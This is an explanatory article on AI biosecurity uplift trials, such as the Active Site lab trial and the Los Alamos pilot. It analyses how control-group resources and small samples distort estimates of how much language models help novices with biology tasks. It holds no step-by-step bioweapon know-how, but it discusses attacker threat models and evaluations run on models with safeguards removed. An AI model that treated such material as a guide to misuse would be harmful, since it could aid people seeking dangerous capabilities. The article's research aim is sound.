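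Novices did better with AI on seven of the eight sets. The main result is that they were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the paper also reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, only about a three-and-a-half-fold increase. The 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio, which is how the paper labels the interval. Odds are successes divided by failures, so at 5% accuracy they are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. The effect is still large, but readers who take "4.16 times more accurate" literally will overestimate it. They may also miss that novices with several of the best models of mid-2025 still got more than four fifths of the answers wrong.

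The choice of scale also affects how the individual results compare. Average scores rose from 0.051 to 0.277 on a test of practical virology problems and from 0.104 to 0.413 on a test about human pathogens. Zhang and colleagues describe the second gap as the larger one, which is true in points (31 against 23) but not as a ratio (4.0 against 5.4).

The control group's scores of 5% may reflect a floor effect. Many questions gave credit only if the participant picked every true statement from a list, so a partly correct answer scored nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted how many changes would have made each answer correct. The treatment group's answers needed fewer changes on all three test sets of this type, at every checkpoint, so strict marking probably didn't create the gap between the groups. The control group's scores also hardly changed over the hours, which suggests that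 more time wouldn't have closed the gap.

The small number of participants is a bigger worry. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the questions in six of the eight sets over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. This let each person serve as their own comparison, but a participant who learned some virology from a chatbot could use it later in the control condition, which would shrink the measured uplift. Low motivation could inflate it. Most of these participants were staff on an hourly wage with no reward for right answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat by secretly using AI. It also gave them little reason to spend an hour and a half digging through search results, hard work that a chatbot largely removes. A determined attacker with the same search engine might well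 have done better than 5%.

Another 47 novices, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and long-form tasks. Each was randomly assigned to one arm and typically did one task. The largest gap in the study was on one of their coding tasks, where scores averaged 0.167 without AI and 0.778 with it.

Their longest task, a virology design problem, produced the only result without uplift. The control group averaged 0.582, and the group with AI averaged 0.534. The researchers had given everyone the published paper on which the problem was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants therefore had to read the right source rather than search for it, which left much less for a model to contribute. If they are right, this is a real case of the substitution described earlier, in which one well-chosen document provided most of the help that several advanced models would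 otherwise have given.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and some models refused to help with it. No group attempted it without the paper, so the study can't separate these causes. Whether the paper made the control group more or less realistic is also unclear. Anyone could have read the paper, but a novice would first have had to work out which paper to read, and that is the kind of help an expert gives. In this respect the control group may have been better equipped than a real novice, which would make a finding of no uplift as misleading as an exaggerated estimate.

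Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which expert scores exist. On the virology test, for example, novices scored 0.277 and experts 0.222. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues, both of which a working scientist would normally have. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so the extra time may explain part of the novices' lead. The comparison shows that AI can help a novice outscore an expert who is working alone and under time pressure, but not whether AI can replace that expert's help.

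The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the best model scored 0.492 by itself and novices with AI scored 0.253. People who learned to use the models more skilfully could presumably gain more than this study found, even with the same models and control group.

### Which results can be compared

Models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, which probably explains at least some of the apparent growth in uplift from nothing to a large effect. But the trials also differed in their tasks, participants and safeguards. RAND scored plans written by teams that included biologists, while Scale AI and SecureBio marked novices' answers to difficult questions. Some of RAND's teams struggled with refusals, whereas Anthropic removed its model's safeguards. Because the trials measured different outcomes, a difference of −0.22 on a nine-point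 scale can't be converted into a figure comparable with an odds ratio of 4.16.

The safest comparisons are within a single study, between groups that did the same task under the same rules, such as Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6 or each treatment group against its own control group. The OpenAI study and the one by Zhang and colleagues have the most similar control conditions, since both allowed the web and barred AI in search results. Their participants, tasks and time limits still differed, so readers can compare the direction of the results but not their size. Readers can compare results from successive Anthropic models if the company kept the tasks, grading, type of participant and control group's resources the same.

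The models in Zhang and colleagues' study were already public, so the study measured the value of AI that anyone could get, rather than what a further release would add.

Control groups given "the internet" also differed in what they could access. Much of the biological literature requires a subscription, for example, so someone with a university login can read far more of it than someone without one. The table lists the resources in six of the studies, and "not disclosed" means that the report does not mention subscriptions.

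| Study | Time allowed | Control group had | Participants with AI had | Journal subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | 1 hour | No control group | Several chatbots and web search | Not disclosed |
| Gopal and colleagues | 1 to 3 hours | No control group | Two versions of Llama 2 and web search | Not disclosed |
| Mouton and colleagues | Up to 80 hours each over 7 weeks | Internet in English, without the dark web | The same, plus one of two chatbots | Academic papers online; print barred |
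| OpenAI | Up to 5 hours for five tasks | Internet without generative AI | Internet plus GPT-4, without refusals for experts | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, acquisition planning | Up to 2 days | Basic internet resources | The same, plus Claude without safeguards | Basic internet resources only |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Web search without AI, and other information sources | The web plus several public models | Not disclosed; one key paper supplied for the longest task |

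## What were control groups given in laboratory studies?

Writing a plan mainly takes information, but growing cells or assembling DNA also takes equipment, materials, practice and perhaps a person to ask when an experiment fails. The baseline toolset in a laboratory study therefore covers more than web access, and the designer has to decide whether it includes a written protocol (the instructions for an experiment), training on the equipment and help from staff. The two studies that describe their control groups in most detail made opposite choices about staff help.

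### What the Active Site trial allowed

The larger of these studies, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 novices could attend 39 four-hour sessions each. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, recruited people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many already knew some biology.

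The study randomly assigned 76 people to a control arm with internet access only and 77 to a treatment arm with the same internet access plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to an arm.

The trial had five tasks: a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core tasks, and together they model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome, which the researchers had named in advance as the main test, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

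Hong and colleagues list the control arm's resources in unusual detail. Participants could freely use search engines (including image search), Wikipedia, YouTube, suppliers' websites, research databases, preprint servers, online courses and online textbooks. They could read question-and-answer sites, discussion forums and social media but not post, comment or vote. They could not use chat rooms, messaging apps, email or AI tools, and the researchers blocked the AI tools. Active Site describes the available journals as open-access, so participants apparently could not read articles that required a subscription.

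Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. They had to work out which method to follow and pick the right materials from a stock list that also included irrelevant ones. Staff gave safety training but no technical help, and participants were not allowed to study the tasks between sessions.

These restrictions suit a novice who works alone, which is the case the researchers wanted to simulate. They are less suitable for someone who can email a supplier or post an innocent-sounding question on a forum. A chatbot can partly replace asking people for help, so barring both arms from doing so probably hurt the control arm more and inflated the measured uplift. Even so, the main result was that the models made no significant difference.

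### What the trial found

Five of the 76 people in the control arm completed all three core tasks (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 people with models (5.2%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the control rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference in points | Ratio |
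|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | +4 | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −3 | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | +6 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +4 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The best evidence that models helped comes from cell culture. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance on a one-sided test for a benefit (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, counting those who never succeeded as taking the whole study period. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025).

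That last figure needs some caution because it has the smallest P value of the trial's comparisons of success rates, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. Limiting the analysis to regular attenders also makes random assignment a weaker safeguard against bias, because having a model could affect who keeps attending. However, exactly 64 people in each arm qualified.

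The largest ratio in the table, 1.58 for measuring RNA, is based on eight successes against five. The virus production result partly reflects success at cell culture, which participants needed before they could attempt to produce the virus. Among those who succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 people with models (26%) and 9 of 42 without (21%) went on to produce the virus, a smaller gap than the table suggests.

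Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimate that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). A fivefold uplift on such tasks therefore looks unlikely for the AI models of mid-2025, though a doubling is still plausible.

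Partial progress also favoured the treatment arm. The researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. For 21 of the steps, the share of people who reached them was larger in the treatment arm than in the control group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, and an early advantage can therefore carry over to each later step.

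Bad advice seems to have held the treatment arm back. In molecular cloning, participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the control arm but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, also found frequent incorrect advice in the participants' chat transcripts. They conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge, which many biologists expect to make novices fail, was not the only barrier. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Rodriguez and colleagues also find that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

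If so, the treatment arm's results will go out of date sooner than the control arm's. These novices achieved the 6.6% success rate with the web and no AI, so better models don't change that result.

### A control group that did worse than planned

The researchers had planned for a control success rate of 18.8% on the core tasks and a treatment rate of 40.4%. They had assumed that 53% of control participants would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production, but the actual rates were 55%, 18% and 12%. Most of the error in the control figure came from cloning and virus production, because the researchers, relying on pilot testing and expert advice, had badly underestimated how hard those tasks would be for beginners.

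Outside forecasters also expected more successes. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came in. The median forecasts were 12% for the control arm and 27% for the treatment arm. Superforecasters were closest to the results, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, perhaps because work that is routine for them is very difficult for a beginner.

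The virologists' forecasts look more accurate as a ratio. Their two medians give a ratio of 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, whereas the superforecasters' medians give 2. The match could easily be luck in such a small group, and a ratio of medians is a crude measure. Still, forecasters can be wrong about what novices can do without a model and roughly right about how much the model multiplies their success.

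The control group's low success rate made the trial much less able to detect uplift. With five successes in the control arm, the planned test would have found a significant benefit only if at least 13 of the 77 people with models (17%, or 2.6 times the control rate) had completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

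### What one or two people can do to a ratio

If only one person in the control arm had completed the core tasks, instead of five, and nothing else had changed, the ratio would have been (4/77) ÷ (1/76), or about 3.9. With two successes it would have been 2.0, and with three it would have been 1.3. Different outcomes for four people would therefore have changed an apparent slight harm into an apparent uplift of nearly fourfold.

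The difference in percentage points would have moved less dramatically, from −1.4 to 3.9, and the researchers' test still would not have been significant (P ≈ 0.19).

The actual successes were also concentrated among a few people. Nine control participants completed virus production, and five of them also completed cloning. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, fewer than two of the nine would have been expected to complete both, since only 18% of the control arm completed cloning. In the treatment arm, four people completed both tasks, where about two would have been expected. Some people were evidently more able or more persistent than the rest, and the primary outcome depended heavily on which arm they happened to join.

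Giving the control arm worse tools could have produced a similar change. If the researchers had blocked YouTube for that arm alone, and four of its five finishers had needed it to finish, the ratio would have been 3.9 even though the models had provided no more help.

### Why YouTube mattered

In the exit survey, participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This doesn't show that YouTube was more useful than all the AI tools together, because people in the treatment arm could divide their answers among several models. They also used language models more than any single internet resource.

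Control participants with internet-only access mostly read in a planning study, but beginners in a laboratory can use the same access to watch an experienced person handle cells and see what healthy ones look like, which is hard to learn from text. A text-only control group would therefore be too weak a baseline for manual work, even if it seemed adequate for a written exam on the same subject.

The treatment arm's answers suggest that models did not make video redundant, though the search records weakly suggest that models replaced some of it. In the control arm, people who searched YouTube more tended to do better at cell culture (an odds ratio of 1.62 for each standard deviation of use, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 2.67), while in the treatment arm there was almost no such link (1.08). But the difference between the arms could easily be chance (P = 0.38), and motivated people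 may both search more and do better. To measure how far a model replaces video, researchers would have to assign access to video at random too, in the four-group design described earlier.

Participants' opinions about the tool they lacked were a poor guide to its value. Between week 2 and week 8, people in the control arm became more convinced that language models would have helped them, while people who had the models became less convinced that the models were helping.

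### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days on a task that involved getting bacteria to make a particular protein. Five could use the internet but not AI, and the other five could use both the internet and o1, an OpenAI model.

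Unlike the Active Site participants, these volunteers, in both arms, got brief guidance from a specialist when they were stuck. Everyone had two attempts. The paper is unclear about whether volunteers also received a written protocol. One passage describes the internet group using online materials to write a protocol, while another refers to "the provided protocol". A complete protocol would have removed much of the searching that both arms of the Active Site trial had to do.

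On the first attempt, one of five control participants and three of five people with o1 completed the whole task. If o1 had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. After the second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives a total of three control successes but describes only one on each attempt, so the control total is either two or three. The ratio of o1 successes to control successes was therefore 3 after one attempt and either 1.3 or 2 after two.

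The researchers warned against taking the control group's success at face value because staff had helped its members. An expert who answers questions does some of what a chatbot does, so the help probably reduced the measured uplift. The help also makes the control group a poor stand-in for a novice working alone, though a reasonable one for a new employee with experienced colleagues.

The false equipment details mentioned earlier came from a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. The researchers replaced it with o1 before this comparison, which seemed to solve the problem, but volunteers complained that o1's answers were too detailed and that sorting through them slowed their work.

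### Other laboratory results

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an even smaller pilot from 2024. Eight people carried out fairly basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did "surprisingly well", including the internet-only group, and this ceiling effect makes the pilot weak evidence about Claude.

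The result is more informative about the control group, and Anthropic took it as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the control arm learned cell culture without a teacher, which supports this view. Anyone who assumes that novices without AI would fail at all laboratory work will therefore overestimate what a model adds, at least for basic techniques. The assumption is closer to the truth for harder work such as cloning and virus production, where success rates were low.

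Anthropic also said it was co-sponsoring a larger study with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. This was evidently the Active Site trial, which the Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and the researchers consulted funders about parts of the design, but Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over it.

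The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported a much larger effect on a different outcome. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they would be with only the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that protocols written by models have proved feasible in a laboratory.

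The fivefold figure is about writing a protocol, not carrying it out, and the ratio alone doesn't show how many more people succeeded. Active Site's participants had to find or devise their own protocols, so a large advantage in writing them should have helped the treatment arm. It may have helped them get started, since participants with models began more tasks and got further, but they completed the core tasks no more often than the control group. Differences in participants, tasks and models could also explain part of the contrast with AISI's result.

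Transformer also reports that, in AISI's internal studies, novices with AI access succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Showing uplift would require comparing their success rate with that of similar novices without AI.

### What small trials and low success rates leave open

A larger trial could narrow the uncertainty, but it would be expensive. By the usual formula, an experiment with a control success rate of 6.6% needs about 250 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. In total, that is more than three times as many people as Active Site recruited. In an article for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the Active Site trial's authors says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Most of the costs are fixed, and the author considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

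After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted a success rate of 7% for people with models in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. If the control rate stayed near 6.6%, a repeat of the same size, with about 75 people per arm, would probably fail to detect either effect. The forecasts may well be too low, given the improvement in advice that Rodriguez and colleagues describe.

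The Los Alamos researchers recommend choosing a task that few or no control participants can complete. This works if the model helps a great deal, but if it helps only modestly, the study will probably show a floor effect, as Active Site's did on its primary outcome.

The same researchers argue that formal significance tests do not make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather collect detailed observations at each stage. Such observations can show why a person failed, as the transcripts from the Active Site trial did, but not how often similar people would have succeeded without the model. Variation between people makes a large control group more necessary, since one talented volunteer in a group of five can raise the success rate by 20 percentage points.

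Even a much larger version of the Active Site trial would still measure the combined effect of a model and its users' ability to get help from it. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the treatment arm never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might seem an obvious thing to show a chatbot. It is unclear whether this held them back, because neither the number of uploads nor total AI use predicted success at cell culture. The article for METR notes that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's effects outside the laboratory.

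Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified the cloning task, and let people do the tasks separately rather than carry one project through from start to finish. The control group's 6.6% success rate is therefore probably higher than the rate for novices who had to arrange everything themselves. It is unclear whether these conditions raised or lowered the measured uplift, because the trial did not test how many people would fail to find a supplier or set up a laboratory, or how much a model would help with either.

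## Should the control group have a fixed list of resources or a free choice?

Researchers can give a control group a fixed list of resources, such as web search, two textbooks and a written protocol, and bar everything else. Or they can let its members use whatever they would use in ordinary life, including paid journals, courses, colleagues and hired experts. Most of the trials described so far fall between the two. In the Active Site trial, people in the control arm could read most of the web but could not ask anyone questions.

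Medical researchers have argued about the same choice for decades, and much of their argument turns on what a trial is for.

### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

*Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (Schwartz and Lellouch, 1967) argued that researchers were confusing two kinds of trial. An explanatory trial tests whether a treatment works in the way a theory predicts, so researchers define the treatments strictly and keep everything else the same. A pragmatic trial helps someone choose between two treatments, so researchers deliver both as doctors would in practice. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* quotes a passage that describes the aim of the first approach as "understanding" and the aim of the second as "decision".

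*Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* discusses an example in which doctors want to compare radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy after 30 days of a drug that may make the tumour more sensitive to it. To find out whether the drug has this effect, they should make the control patients wait too, so that everyone starts radiotherapy on day 31 and the groups differ only in the drug. To decide which treatment to use, they should start the control patients on radiotherapy immediately, because no doctor would make patients wait if they weren't getting the drug. If tumours grow during those 30 days, making the control patients wait would make the drug look more useful than it would be in practice.

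A researcher may want to know whether a model's advice helps people who have otherwise identical resources. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how much more people would achieve if they could add it to everything else they have. Some features of published trials suit only the researcher's question. For example, OpenAI and Active Site both trained their control participants to use language models. This kept the groups alike, but someone without AI would have no reason to spend time on that training.

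Few trials are purely pragmatic or purely explanatory, as *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* points out. Whether the control group gets a fixed list or a free choice is also partly a separate question. Turner, Huntley and colleagues (2024), in *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions*, distinguish "unrestricted" usual care, where control patients get whatever their doctors would normally provide, from "defined" usual care, where the researchers specify it in advance. Researchers can base a defined comparator on current practice, so a fixed list can still be realistic.

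### What a fixed list gains and loses

*Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) describes an unusually strict fixed list in a harmless setting. The researchers randomly assigned university students to work with ChatGPT, Google, a PDF of their course textbook on data privacy, or no tools. Everyone in the textbook group had the same book and nothing else, so another team could repeat that condition exactly. But the researchers acknowledge that students often combine resources, and no group had both the textbook and Google. The design also compares ChatGPT with other tools rather than measuring what it adds to them.

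Enforcing a list can also bias the comparison. The researchers reminded students to use only their assigned tool, and removed five who did not follow instructions. If the students who found the textbook least helpful were also the most tempted to look elsewhere, removing them would leave a textbook group made up mostly of students the book suited. Schwartz and Lellouch would have kept such people in a pragmatic trial, because people don't always stick to a treatment in practice.

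A fixed list reduces the variation between participants, so the experiment needs fewer of them. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference if each arm has about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the model adds 5 points, the experiment needs about 64 people per arm. If free choice raised the standard deviation to 14, because only some participants have a biologist in the family to ask, it would need about 125. For dangerous subjects, a list also lets researchers check the sources beforehand and stops participants from asking strangers about the task.

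A fixed list may be too poor to represent what people can use without AI. ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), an international guideline for drug trials, tells readers to consider whether a treatment that seems less effective was simply used at too low a dose. An uplift experiment would have the same problem if it limited the control group to an old textbook and half an hour of web search. The guideline also warns about recruiting patients who have already failed to improve on the control treatment. The equivalent in an uplift experiment would be recruiting people who are unusually bad at finding things online.

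A fixed list can also help the control group too much, because it saves people the work of finding the right sources. This may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' longest task.

Medical ethics gives clinical trials some protection against weak control groups that uplift experiments lack. Turner and colleagues reviewed 16 articles on choosing usual care. Two of the articles describe critical care trials whose designers misjudged usual care, with serious or fatal consequences for control patients. An ethics committee therefore has a strong reason to ask what the control group will get. In an uplift experiment, a poor toolset misleads people who later rely on the result but does not harm the control participants, so the committee has much less reason to object.

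### What free choice gains and loses

With a free choice, the researchers don't have to guess what people would use. Bean and colleagues let their control group investigate a medical problem as they would at home. Free choice also shows how having a model changes people's use of other resources. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found that people with models made fewer internet searches than the control group. A model might save someone an afternoon of searching but lead them to miss a page that would have corrected its mistake. An estimate of what happens when people get the model should include both effects, and a study that made everyone read the same sources would miss them.

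Free choice makes the result harder to interpret, though, because the result depends on a mix of resources that may differ between groups of participants. Medical trials that compare a treatment with usual care have a similar problem. *Methodological limitations of psychosocial interventions in patients with an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD)* reviews 12 studies, eight of which used a usual care group. Two of the eight did not describe that care, and it differed greatly among the others. According to the review, more intensive usual care makes the measured difference smaller. An uplift experiment with free choice would need to record what each person used and for how long. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a small uplift was due to a weak model or to a control group that got good help from friends.

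A deeper problem is that volunteers may not choose what the people they represent would choose. Someone on an hourly wage is unlikely to pay for a consultant or write to ten professors, but a determined attacker might. On the other hand, an honest volunteer can ask a biologist friend for help with the task, whereas an attacker has to keep the purpose secret. Free choice is therefore most convincing when the participants are the people the researchers want to learn about, as in Bean and colleagues' study. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers studying misuse often cannot recruit those people. Someone then has to draw up some kind of list of what an attacker would use.

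The best design for misuse studies is probably a compromise that Turner and colleagues call "constrained usual care" in their review, in which participants choose freely within limits. In an uplift experiment, each limit should match one that the person being modelled would face. For example, a ban on asking for help can represent an attacker's need for secrecy. Active Site's rule against studying between sessions is harder to justify this way because a real novice could read every evening, although the rule made it easier to control what each arm used.

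### Which step each resource helps with

The effect of leaving out a resource depends on which step of the task it helps with and whether the model helps with the same step. The table gives the likely effect of withholding each resource from both arms. These are predictions based on how people use the resources, because the published trials did not assign each resource separately.

| Resource | Steps it mainly helps with | Likely effect on uplift of withholding it from both arms |
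|---|---|---|
| Web search | Finding methods, facts and suppliers | Raises it |
| Textbook | Understanding the background | Raises it, unless people need the book to check the model |
| Ready-made protocol | Finding and planning a method | Raises it if the model is good at planning; can lower it if the model mainly helps with the practical work |
| Video | Handling equipment and recognising a good result | Little change, or lowers it |
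| Forum where people may ask | Solving a particular problem | Raises it |
| Human expert | Every step, especially diagnosing failures | Raises it, unless people need the expert to correct the model |

Web search and chatbots both supply facts, so one can replace the other for much of a task. Search also lets people check what a model tells them, so withholding it would hurt the treatment arm too, especially if the model often makes mistakes. Withholding textbooks would also hurt that arm. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. A textbook could provide some of that knowledge and so help people gain more from the model.

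A ready-made protocol has the most complicated effect because it can remove a whole step. Consider an invented example in which people must first obtain a workable method and then carry it out. Of those who have a method, 25% carry it out successfully without the model and 30% with it. The model helps much more with obtaining the method.

| The protocol is | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift | Ratio |
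|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked for everyone | 10% × 25% = 2.5% | 60% × 30% = 18% | 15.5 points | 7.2 |
| Online for people to find | 40% × 25% = 10% | 80% × 30% = 24% | 14 points | 2.4 |
| Supplied to everyone | 100% × 25% = 25% | 100% × 30% = 30% | 5 points | 1.2 |

Supplying the protocol removes the step where the model was most useful, so most of the uplift disappears. Blocking it triples the ratio, because the control group must invent a protocol that many of its members could have found. If real users would have to search for a protocol, the middle row is the right one to use, since supplying the protocol understates the uplift and blocking it overstates the uplift.

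If the model helps only with the practical work, supplying a protocol can increase the uplift in points, because more people reach the step where the model is useful. Suppose 40% of people find the protocol with or without the model, and the model raises the success rate at carrying it out from 25% to 50%. If people have to find the protocol, overall success rises from 10% to 20%, an uplift of 10 points. If everyone receives it, success rises from 25% to 50%, an uplift of 25 points. The model doubles the success rate in both cases.

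Researchers can separate these possibilities by scoring each step. In the Los Alamos pilot, four of the five control participants and all five people with AI completed the first day's work at the first attempt. On the second day, one of the four remaining control participants succeeded, compared with three of the five people with AI. Everyone who reached the third day completed it. The groups were tiny, but the second-day gap is a reason to look at what people needed that day. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also recommends letting people attempt every segment of a task even if they failed the one before, so that each step has a full control group.

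In the Active Site trial, models seemed largely unable to teach what a video shows. When that is the case, withholding video lowers success in both arms and may reduce the uplift in percentage points. This could change as models get better at judging photographs and live video from a laboratory bench.

A forum is the closest of these resources to a chatbot, because a person can describe a particular problem and get an answer to it. Banning participants from posting, as Active Site did, therefore probably raises uplift. But answers on a forum may take days or never come, and the questions are public, so the ban is more realistic for someone with a harmful aim.

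### A human expert as the alternative to AI

A good expert can do nearly everything a chatbot does and can also watch a person do the physical work. Giving both groups an expert should therefore greatly reduce measured uplift, unless the expert helps mainly by telling people which of the model's answers to ignore.

The amount of expert help matters as much as whether it is available, because an expert who stands beside the bench all day can help much more than one who answers a weekly email. Both arms also have to receive the same help. In the Los Alamos pilot, specialists could help participants write another prompt, which would mainly have benefited people with the AI, so the two arms may not have received equivalent support.

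A study of whether a model can replace an expert should put the expert in a separate arm, so that one group has the web alone, another has the web and the model, and a third has the web and an expert. Suppose 28% of people with the model succeed and 30% of people with the expert do. If only 10% succeed with the web alone, the model adds 18 percentage points and the expert adds 20. If 27% succeed with the web alone, neither kind of help made much difference, and the similar results do not show that the model is as good as an expert. ICH makes the same point about drug trials. Similar results for a new drug and an established one do not show that the new drug works unless the established drug worked in that trial.

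Such a trial would need roughly 1,000 people in each of those two arms to have an 80% chance of showing that the model is no more than 5 percentage points worse than the expert, if both really gave a success rate of 30%. That is many times more people than the Active Site trial recruited. A smaller trial could still rule out a much bigger gap, or compare partial progress.

### Matching the toolset to the person

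*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that researchers should start with an explicit threat model, which describes the attacker's aims, skills and resources. For example, a task that requires expensive software is not representative if the attacker is a lone person with little skill. The specialists Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested standard bundles of control resources for common settings, such as academic research. As the following cases show, a fixed list or free choice that is fair for one person can be badly wrong for another.

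A lone novice has web search, videos, online textbooks and forums, and perhaps enough money for a short course, but nobody to provide a protocol or explain why an experiment failed. Giving the control group internet access without outside help approximates this situation reasonably well, especially if participants have weeks rather than hours. A completely free choice of resources could be too generous, because participants may have knowledgeable friends whom a secretive attacker could not ask.

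The participants in an uplift study have to suit the resources the control group may use. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers invited more than 7,000 people to join a study of non-experts and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They checked the degrees, coursework and AI experience of the more than 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527 usable "red teams", or simulated attackers. The study set out to measure uplift over existing public tools, which it took to mean internet access. That baseline leaves out public AI models, and it suits someone working alone better than it suits a student with a department full of specialists.

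A control group with only web search is clearly too weak to represent a trained graduate student. Graduate students can usually read subscription journals, borrow working protocols from their laboratory and ask colleagues for help. Colleagues provide much of the troubleshooting that a chatbot offers, so leaving them out will probably inflate the measured uplift. A student with a harmful aim could still ask them about most ordinary techniques without arousing suspicion.

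This case matters because some past attackers were not novices. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with postgraduate scientific training. Results from novices may not apply to people with that training. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that the effect of models on cell culture depended on previous biology experience (P = 0.27), but 84% of their participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists.

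Free choice is practical for graduate students, because researchers can recruit them and let them work in their usual surroundings. The main difficulty is that some have much better colleagues than others. A crossover design would help. Each student would do one task with the model and a similar task without it, in random order. Students would then have the same colleagues to consult in both conditions, although what they learned in the first task could affect the second.

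A funded team can buy equipment, pay for training and hire people with the skills it lacks. A fixed list of websites and textbooks gives the control group far less than that, but letting it choose freely would be expensive, slow and, for dangerous subjects, unsafe. A workable compromise might be for researchers to give teams in both arms the same budget for time with a panel of vetted experts, and to record every hour they use.

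The success rate alone could miss most of the model's effect on such a team. Suppose 60% of teams succeed without the model, using 200 hours of expert help on average, and 62% succeed with it, using 80 hours. The uplift is 2 percentage points, but the model has also replaced 120 hours of expert help. For an attacker, that could mean fewer outsiders who might get suspicious and report the plan. The model could also help a funded team more than a novice, because the team's experts would recognise bad advice and know how to use good advice. A trial with web access alone could therefore overestimate or underestimate the uplift for a funded team.

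RAND's trial, which used teams of three, comes closest among those described so far, but none of them reports giving its control group a budget to hire anyone.

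## How do weak comparison groups arise, and how much do they distort results?

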